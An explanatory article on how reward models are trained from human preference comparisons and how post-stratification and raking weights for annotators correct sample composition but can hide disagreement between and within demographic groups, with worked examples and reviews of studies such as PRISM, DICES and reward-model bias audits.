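# How reweighting human preference data can hide subgroup disagreement in reward models

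## Preference data, reward models and annotator weights

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which answer people preferred when comparing two or more. They then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the comparisons are called annotators, and some papers call them "raters" or "labelers".

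Annotators are usually paid contractors, and there is little reason to expect even thousands of them to share the opinions of everyone who will use the model. Opinion pollsters have a standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample: they count some respondents more heavily than others, so that the weighted sample matches the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. Researchers have applied this method to annotators. It can correct a reward model that reflects the wrong mix of people, but it can also make the data look representative while the average hides disagreement between groups.

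### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Answer A advises refusing. Answer B suggests lending a small sum that the user could afford to lose. An annotator picks A. The record of this choice contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It may also contain an annotator ID, but a standard reward model does not take that ID as an input.

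The usual recipe for the next step dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, altered to output a single number instead of the next word.

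An assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the annotators' choices to these numbers. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. The formula, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of picking A, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

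Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For N comparisons, with c for the chosen answer and d for the rejected one, the loss to minimize is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice, and the training loss is the average over all records. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the record adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores 2 points lower, the record adds 2.13, and training will push the two scores towards the annotator's order.

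This loss depends only on the differences between answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt does not change the loss. It also counts every record once, rather than every person once. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. An "unweighted" reward model trained on such data therefore gives some people several times the influence of others. An annotator weight is a number that multiplies every term in the sum that comes from that annotator.

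In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the language model in the range where the scores are meaningful. This stage can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By this point, the annotator's view about the brother has only a small effect on the scores, which don't depend on who asks the question.

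Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the penalized objective just described, the reward can be written in terms of how much more probable an answer is under the trained language model than under the original one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the same comparisons. Since the DPO loss is also an average over annotators' choices, the same questions apply about whose choices count and how much.

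### Composition and spread

A pool of annotators can mislead if it contains the wrong people (a problem of composition), or if it contains the right people but they disagree and the training procedure keeps only their average (a problem of spread).

Researchers have been concerned about who the labelers are since they first used this method on language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a survey of its labelers. The 21 who replied were varied but more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models carried over to new people by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell only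 from 72.4% to 69.6%, but all five groups were hired through the same process, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would fit the general public.

In the same project, training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. A single label doesn't show whether labelers would have been nearly unanimous or evenly split. The 73% figure also doesn't show why labelers disagreed. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, some from pairs of answers that are about equally good, and some from different values.

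An invented example shows why weighting corrects only the composition of the annotator pool. Suppose half the population is under 40, but 80% of the annotators are. Suppose 80% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer the blunt refusal, answer A. A then wins 70% of the comparisons in the raw data, but would win 55% in the population. Giving each older annotator four times the weight of each younger one corrects the imbalance and brings A's share down to 55%.

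Young and old are still 50 points apart after weighting, but the weighted figure of 55% would be the same if every age group in the country split 55 to 45. The weighted data therefore doesn't help a reward model distinguish these two populations. Weighting changes how much each group contributes to the average, but the average doesn't show how far apart the groups are.

Reweighting only partly corrects even the composition of the annotator pool. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes, in a discussion of polling, that demographic weighting removes only the bias that comes from the mix of the weighting variables, and that differences within each combination of traits remain. If the older people who sign up for annotation work like blunt advice more than others their age do, giving them more weight makes that unrepresentative preference count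 for more.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes two problems. Few datasets come from suitably representative or diverse annotators, partly because annotation is expensive, and even when the annotators are representative, the reward model may not account for the distribution of their preferences. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that even a diverse pool of annotators can produce a reward model that represents only one view. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three answers to each of 107 locally relevant prompts, with three people per prompt, and to mark every answer they found acceptable. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to most of their judges, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded another with majority support.

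That figure needs careful interpretation because the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. At that rate, independent random votes would produce two or more majority-backed answers for about 80% of prompts. The study therefore shows how often picking a single winner hides an acceptable runner-up. It does not show that Malaysian groups disagreed with one another, and Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model.

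### Two families of weights

*Demographic weights* depend on who the annotator is. They are usually meant to match a target population, and the standard techniques, post-stratification and raking, come from survey statistics. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies post-stratification to annotators, then copies records in proportion to their weights so that ordinary training code can use them. Weights can also reflect what is at stake for a group rather than its share of the census. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to weight that group's labelers more heavily.

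*Reliability weights* depend on how the annotator answers. Annotators who contradict their own earlier choices, or who often disagree with the others, get less influence. Removing someone from the pool is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. In that sense, OpenAI's 2022 screening, which selected contractors partly on their agreement with the company's researchers, was a form of reliability weighting. Reliability weighting and post-stratification were both familiar in language processing before RLHF became common. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) lists confidence scores for individual annotators, as well as post-stratification to counter selection bias.

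Demographic weights and reliability weights can conflict. In the example above, an older annotator who regularly sides with other older people gets a high demographic weight because that group is under-represented. But the same annotator disagrees with most of the pool, which would count as poor work under a reliability score based on agreement.

The right treatment depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature drawn from the public. Agreement between annotators is a sensible test of quality if they are all trying to match the designers or get a fact right. Coyne argues that the test is inappropriate when they are supposed to represent a population, since there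 is then no reason to expect them to agree. By the same reasoning, demographic weights make little sense for a project like InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

A *group difference* is a gap between what two groups prefer at the same time, such as the 50 points between young and old. A *subgroup shift* is a change in what one group prefers between two rounds of data collection. Suppose that a year later the share of younger people who prefer answer A has fallen from 80% to 60%, while the share of older people who prefer it has risen from 30% to 50%. The weighted average is 55% in both years, so anyone who looks only at that number will conclude that nothing has changed. Conversely, if preferences stay fixed but the second round recruits equal numbers of young and old people, the unweighted average drops from 70% to 55%, which could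 be mistaken for a change in preferences. Weighting guards against this second error, but it doesn't reveal shifts that cancel out.

### Preference data in 2026

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) describes how developers now collect and use comparisons. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A developer typically signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Chat applications also collect thumbs up or down, or choices between two answers, from their users.

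Developers prefer comparisons between answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one. This makes a subgroup shift harder to establish, because the second round may differ from the first in its answers as well as its annotators.

AI models now do much of the comparing. According to Lambert, one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. AI feedback has become a default method, though it has not fully replaced people. NVIDIA has documented using both human comparisons from the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. The proportions of human and AI feedback used for the newest models are not public. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study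 has mapped where human or AI feedback works better across all domains. Demographic weights cannot be applied to the AI judgments, because an AI judge has no age or place of residence.

For the human share, the obstacle is missing information. A demographic weight requires the traits of each annotator, and researchers may have to collect these themselves. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from the main language-processing venues reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. These are the shares of tasks from 2022 to 2025 for which the paper reported a given trait:

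| Trait of the annotators | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Country of residence | 14.7% |
| Gender | 8.3% |
| Age | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.7% |

The rate for education is much higher, at 47%, but it includes every task whose paper described the annotators as experts, which was 37% of tasks. The audit also covers annotation of every kind, and only about 14% of the tasks in those years were comparison or preference tasks. Data that can be used for weighting is probably rarer still, because a paper can report the average age of its annotators without releasing a file that links each person's age to their choices.

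The Community Alignment project recruited 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in two waves during 2025, and asked for their own opinions instead of having them apply a rubric. Yet Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their collection methods, and calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The public evidence on demographic reweighting therefore comes mainly from papers by researchers who could choose their annotators or use one of the few datasets that record who the annotators were.

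## How much annotator groups disagree, and how much demographics explain

Average gaps between groups in real annotation data appear to be much smaller than the 50-point gap between younger and older people in the invented loan example. Men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White annotators rate the same answers somewhat differently, but people who share one of these traits also disagree a great deal with one another. Demographic weights can adjust only for differences between groups, so their usefulness depends on how much of the disagreement is between groups rather than within them.

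### Group differences in ratings of the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 pairs of prompt and answer all related to gender, and an average of 3.1 people rated each pair. Many answers were offensive because an uncensored model wrote them, sometimes with instructions such as "respond as a believer in patriarchy".

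Raters of the same pair gave different ratings in 85% of cases. This includes cases where one rater chose "agree" and another "strongly agree", so it is a poor measure of how serious the disagreements were. To test whether ratings differed between groups, the researchers fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of a higher rating while holding the other recorded traits constant. The table below lists the statistically significant effects. Its last column shows a group member's chance of giving a high rating when a similar person in the comparison group has a 50% chance.

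| Group (comparison group) | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men (women) | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black (White) | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black (White) | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
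| Aged 51–60 (18–30) | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The paper's abstract describes these effects as men rating answers "18% less toxic" and Black participants rating them 44% higher on emotional awareness. Those percentages are changes in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. The regressions tested 70 effects, of which three or four would look significant by chance. At least three of the seven significant effects survive a strict correction for multiple testing, including the gender difference on stereotypical bias. The evidence for the gender difference on toxicity is weaker. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

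Ali and colleagues also measured agreement within each group, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more than if their ratings had been shuffled at random. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. Women therefore disagreed with other women 62% as much as they would by chance. The figure for Black participants is based on little data. There were 138 of them, and each gave five answers, so probably no more than about a hundred pairs had two Black raters.

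The researchers next tested whether these differences carry over into a trained model. They fine-tuned seven open language models separately on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimization and the same number of ratings per group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The choice of group had a measurable but small effect, and only on the quality that was rated.

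Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, but the models trained on their ratings unexpectedly scored lower. Generous raters may distinguish less sharply between good and bad answers, which would leave less for a model to learn. GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may also be closer to those of liberal and White raters. Although the models' scores differ, they don't show which model serves its own group better.

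A further experiment compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Keeping every rating as a separate training example lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained models. Averaging the ratings for each pair lowered it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and picking one rating at random by 0.146. Using only pairs on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but this discarded about 85% of the pairs.

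The paper emphasizes that keeping all ratings worked 53% better than majority voting, and concludes that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average erases the spread of opinion. It is more likely that majority voting did worse because it discards how strongly the outvoted raters objected. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it does not show whether a minority's preferences survived training.

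### Why it matters who rated the same item

Three ratings per pair are enough to estimate average differences between groups over thousands of ratings, but too few to identify which answers divide the groups. Two datasets that researchers often use on this subject take opposite approaches to the problem.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and their wishes for AI in a survey, then held about six conversations each with chatbots on topics they chose. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. It includes samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. The dataset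 as a whole still leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people, as *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalized models, also notes.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had many people judge the same conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, leaving 104. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. DICES is only indirectly relevant to reward models because raters judged whether a conversation was harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe, rather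 than choosing between two answers.

Men and women in PRISM almost never judged the same pairs of answers, because each participant wrote their own prompts. This makes differences between the groups hard to interpret. Suppose women preferred the longer answer in 70% of their comparisons and men in 60%. Women may like longer answers more, or they may have asked questions that needed longer answers. If both groups had judged the same pairs, the second explanation would be ruled out. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, could not use PRISM because so few pairs were judged by more than one person.

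Even DICES has limited statistical power to detect group differences on any one conversation. Its 104 raters include 57 women and 47 men. If opinion is about evenly divided, the gap between women and men has to reach roughly 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The usual three to five raters per item are too few for such a comparison. Comparing combinations of traits is harder still, because dividing 104 people into 12 groups leaves about nine in each. Some researchers have addressed this problem by fitting multilevel models to DICES.

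Kirk and colleagues partly got around the problem by looking for prompts that several participants happened to phrase almost identically. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People still preferred different answers to the same question. With so few people per question, this is better evidence of differences between individuals than between groups.

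The same project also shows how an average can hide a group's losses. The researchers simulated panels of 100 people drawn at random from the American sample, had each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of White participants tended to pick models that suited the whole population better than those picked by representative panels, but non-White participants were worse off. No model was the favorite of a majority, and the best one had a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating in an opening turn.

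Datasets for training reward models rarely allow such checks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse annotators who each rate different answers, which makes disagreement impossible to estimate. In other datasets, several people rate the same answers, but the disagreement is filtered out before release. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected judgments from three to five people on each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. The released data therefore shows much more agreement than there was among the annotators.

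Language model leaderboards can also hide disagreement. *Whose Gold?* examined datasets in which two pools of annotators had judged the same items. The pools often disagreed on individual items and still produced identical rankings of the models. A developer who compared only the rankings would wrongly conclude that the choice of annotators made no difference.

### How much of the variation traits explain

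A common measure of a trait's importance is the share of variance in ratings that it explains. This is 0% if knowing the trait doesn't improve a guess about someone's rating, and 100% if it makes the guess perfect. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used regressions to predict annotations from facts about the annotators, and found that those facts explained less than 10% of the variance in many language tasks.

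The most recent figures are lower. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, looked only at variation between people who had rated the same item. No single trait explained more than 1.7% of it in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN, a set of offensiveness ratings, or 6.2% in D3CODE, a cross-cultural one. They also compared pairs of annotators. Two people agreed between 63% and 71% of the time overall, depending on the dataset, and sharing a demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points. (A set of measures called GRASP builds on the same comparison of agreement within and across groups.)

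These numbers make group differences look negligible, but they are easy to misread. Take a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, and two groups of equal size. The share of variance that group membership explains is then the square of the gap between the groups:

- A gap of 10 points explains 1% of the variance.
- A gap of 20 points explains 4%.
- A gap of 50 points, as in the loan example, explains 25%.

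Applied in reverse, this rule converts 1.7% to a gap of about 13 points. The rule also applies to the difference in agreement, so 3.1 percentage points corresponds to a gap of about 18 points. The conversion is rough because many traits have more than two categories and the gap varies from item to item. Pollsters would still consider a gap of 13 or 18 points between men and women large, but it would help little in guessing any one person's opinion.

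The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group's average as a guide to its individual members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group averages improve a model that has already learned from individuals. They used 111,780 judgments from 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these groups at random.

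The real groups gave no significant improvement over the baseline or the random groups. For women, macro F1 (a score that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally) was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. The baseline was already trained on about 20 judgments from each annotator, so the result means that demographic traits add little to a person's own record. The groups may still have differed in their average judgments.

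A harder test is to predict ratings by annotators who were not in the training data, because the model has none of their earlier ratings to learn from. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and 2,614 American annotators across five tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. For annotators who appeared in training, adding their age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions, but adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, the four traits made almost no difference.

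The model improved because it used demographic traits to identify individual annotators. The gains came from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. When many annotators shared a profile, knowing it brought no consistent benefit. In training data with small demographic cells, an apparent group preference may therefore be that of only one or two people.

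Wang and colleagues think that studies of this kind underestimate the effect of demographics because they score predictions one person at a time. They treat a judgment as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the item, how the annotator's traits shift that view, and a personal remainder. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the shifts due to traits. In their trained models, demographic information did not improve predictions of individual judgments. For predictions of the whole pool's average, it cut the mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 when the model also reasoned about how the annotator's background might matter.

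Both findings can therefore be true. Reweighting works on averages, so it needs groups to differ on average and does not need traits to predict individuals. But the size of the gap limits what it can achieve. With two groups, the effect of demographic weights on the overall result is:

change in the average = (population share − sample share) × gap

In the loan example, the younger group's share of the pool was 30 points too high, so a 50-point gap between the groups shifted the result by 15 points. With a 13-point gap, the same pool would shift the result by only 4 points, and weighting would change the winner only for pairs that were already nearly tied.

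Reweighting annotators by group leaves the disagreement within each group unchanged. If age explains 2% of the variation in judgments of an answer, the other 98% is among people of the same age, and weighting by age cannot correct an imbalance there. Weighting by more traits helps to the extent that they explain more of the variation, but few developers record them.

Some of the disagreement that demographics don't explain is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. But some of it comes from stable differences in taste, morals or experience that cut across age and gender. In *Beyond Demographics*, models given annotators' IDs were also better at reproducing the spread of ratings on contested texts, which would not have been possible if the disagreement were pure noise.

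### Whose preferences trained reward models match

Two studies from 2025 examined finished reward models, rather than annotators, to see which groups they match. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 opinion questions from Pew Research, an American polling organization. Yang converted each model's scores into percentages, as if they were poll results, and compared them with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

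How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model, with scores for all PRISM participants ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and barely consistent for US citizenship (0.05). The best match was with people in the American South with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that reward models copy the views of educated annotators.

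One reason for caution is that converting scores into percentages makes a reward model whose scores lie close together look like a population with evenly divided opinions. Such a model will match whichever groups are divided, so part of the stable order could come from the conversion rather than from shared opinions. Another reason is that survey options differ from the long answers that reward models normally score.

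Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used a more direct measure. They took pairs of answers that PRISM participants had scored, and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant. For each trait they reported the gap between the group that the model agreed with most and the group it agreed with least. Across the nine models, the ranges were:

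| Trait | Gap in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |

The gap between groups is especially large for religion, which demographic weights often leave out. But the measure exaggerates differences for traits with many categories, because the groups with the highest and lowest agreement will be further apart by chance among ten groups, some of them tiny, than among three. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model might agree less often with one religious group either because it predicts that group's preferences less accurately or because the group asked about subjects on which the answers were harder to tell apart.

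In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group. They found that a reward model scored the non-religious versions above those of every religious group. Since no member of these groups wrote the answers, the test may reflect how GPT-4o portrays a Muslim or a Buddhist more than it reflects real preferences.

The researchers then fine-tuned reward models to give different groups' supposed answers more equal scores. For one model based on Llama 3.2, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, while its score on a standard test of chat answers fell from 91.6 to 81.8. The method narrows the gaps by making the answers' scores more similar, without giving the model new information about what any group prefers.

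## How post-stratification and raking compute annotator weights

Post-stratification and raking both need annotators' recorded traits and population figures for the same traits, usually from a census or a large official survey. Neither method uses the annotators' answers, so one set of weights can serve for every question in a survey, as Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) point out in *balance*, a guide to Meta's open-source weighting software. The methods differ in how detailed the population figures have to be.

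### Post-stratification

A cell is one combination of traits, such as women under 30 with a degree. Post-stratification gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

In the loan example, younger people made up 80% of the annotators and 50% of the population. Each younger annotator therefore gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625, and each older annotator gets 50/20 = 2.5, four times as much.

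With two traits there are more cells. Suppose that 100 annotators include 70 young people and 70 people with a degree, while only 40% of the population is young and 40% has a degree. Suppose also that a census shows how the two traits combine:

| Cell | Annotators | Population share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 50 | 24% | 0.48 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 16% | 0.80 |
| Older, degree | 20 | 16% | 0.80 |
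| Older, no degree | 10 | 44% | 4.40 |

The weights add up to 100, and the weighted pool matches the population in every cell.

A person's weight depends on everyone else in the sample, although a data file lists it like a fact about that person. In *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, Gelman (2007) gives the example of seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The polls had the same design and target population, but the weight of a man relative to a woman ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each sample contained a different mix of respondents. Similarly, if a developer hires 20 more older annotators, the weights of all the existing annotators change.

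Post-stratification fails when a cell is empty. If the pool has no older people without a degree, there are no answers to weight up, and the formula divides by zero. Empty cells quickly become common as traits are added. Seven traits with four categories each make 16,384 cells, about eleven times the number of participants in PRISM. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* could post-stratify on 204 combinations of sex, age group and Korean province because none was empty, but its dataset has a million artificial profiles.

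The usual remedy is to merge small cells with their neighbors, which assumes that the merged groups have similar preferences. Population figures can also be missing. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers rarely know how more than two or three traits combine in a population.

Giorgi and colleagues used tweets from six million users to predict life satisfaction and health in about 2,000 US counties. Standard weighting to match each county's census figures did not improve the predictions, and often made them worse. This was partly because some cells were sparse, and partly because the researchers had to infer users' age, gender, income and education from their tweets. Predictions improved after they merged sparse cells, smoothed the estimates and corrected the distribution of the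 inferred traits. Anyone who infers annotators' traits instead of asking for them could run into the same problem.

### Raking

Raking needs only the marginal distributions, such as the share of young people and the share of people with a degree. It adjusts the weights to match the distribution of one trait, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. In *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009) explain the name by comparing the process to smoothing soil by raking it back and forth in two perpendicular directions.

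Take the same 100 annotators, but suppose the developer knows only the two targets of 40% young and 40% with a degree. The first step matches age. Young people make up 70% of the pool, so their weights are multiplied by 40/70, and those of older people by 60/30. The weighted pool is now 40% young, but 68.6% of it has a degree. The second step multiplies the weights of graduates by 40/68.6 and those of everyone else by 60/31.4. This corrects education but pushes the young share down to 38.5%, so the procedure returns to age. The table shows the total weight in each cell after each step:

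| Step | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Match age | 28.6 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Match education | 16.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 38.2 |
| Match age | 17.3 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 37.2 |
| Match education | 17.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 37.3 |

After two rounds, both traits match their targets to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Dividing each cell's total by its number of annotators gives the weight for each annotator: 0.35 for young graduates, 1.14 for young people without a degree and for older graduates, and 3.73 for older people without a degree.

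Raking real data usually takes three to ten rounds, according to Battaglia and colleagues. Convergence can be slow if a category contains less than 1% of the sample, and they suggest considering whether to merge any category below about 2%. The trait adjusted last matches its target exactly, so they recommend adjusting the most important one last. In annotation data, people commonly decline to state a trait. If 4.3% of the sample didn't answer, Battaglia and colleagues add a "missing" category of 4.3% to the target and shrink the other categories in proportion.

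### What raking leaves unmatched

The raked pool matches the population on age and on education, but not on their combination. Young graduates have 17.3% of the weight, although they are 24% of the population in the census table above. Older people without a degree have 37.3% instead of 44%.

The reason is that raking preserves the sample's odds ratio, a measure of how strongly two traits go together. In the original pool it is (50 × 10) / (20 × 20) = 1.25, so the odds of having a degree are 1.25 times as high for young annotators as for older ones. Naszodi (2023), in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, which uses the technical name for raking, gives a short proof that this ratio cannot change. Each step multiplies a whole row or column of the two-by-two table by a constant. The top and bottom of the odds ratio each contain one cell from that row or column, so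 the constant cancels. In the final table the ratio is (17.3 × 37.3) / (22.7 × 22.7), which is again 1.25, apart from rounding. The population's odds ratio in the example is (24 × 44) / (16 × 16), or about 4.1, which raking cannot recover because the two targets don't determine it.

Of all the tables that meet the targets, raking picks the one closest to the sample by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Naszodi shows that for a random sample this is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the population table, the one that makes the observed sample most probable. But annotators are not a random sample. Their odds ratio will resemble the population's if education has the same effect on the chance of joining at every age. The two will differ if an annotation platform appeals especially to retired teachers, for example. *Auxiliary information*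 (2018), a mathematical study of raking, notes that the final table still deviates from the true population in a complicated way.

If the preference gap between graduates and non-graduates is the same at every age, the errors in the four cells cancel out and the overall average is right. Suppose instead that 80% of young graduates prefer answer A, compared with 50% of everyone else. A then wins 65% of the unweighted comparisons, 55.2% after raking, and 57.2% in the population. Raking removes most of the error but leaves A's share two points too low.

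The error is larger within groups. In the population, 68% of young people prefer A, but the figure in the raked data is 63% because too few of its young people are graduates. For this reason, Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a single subgroup if a method that uses the combined distribution is available. When a census does report how two traits combine, Battaglia and colleagues suggest raking on the combination as if it were a single trait.

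### The assumption within each cell

Even perfect cell weights depend on an assumption about people who did not take part. Gelman states it as random sampling within cells, so everyone with the same recorded traits must have been equally likely to be sampled. Statisticians also call such data "missing at random", which means that once the traits are known, a person's chance of taking part does not depend on the answers they would have given.

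Weights can magnify the error when this assumption is false. In the loan example, 30% of older people prefer answer A. If 45% of older annotators prefer it, the 15-point difference adds 3 points to the unweighted result, because older people make up 20% of the pool. Weighting raises their share to 50%, so the same difference adds 7.5 points. Weighting still helps overall because it corrects a larger error in the age mix, but the added error offsets part of that benefit.

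Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) note in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* that raking is inconsistent if its traits don't fully account for who takes part, meaning that the estimate doesn't approach the truth as the sample grows. Sarig and colleagues describe the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted from about 2.4 million replies that President Franklin Roosevelt would lose. He won 62% of the vote. Research suggests that the main cause of the error was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back a reply. Matching the sample on age and sex would not have corrected this.

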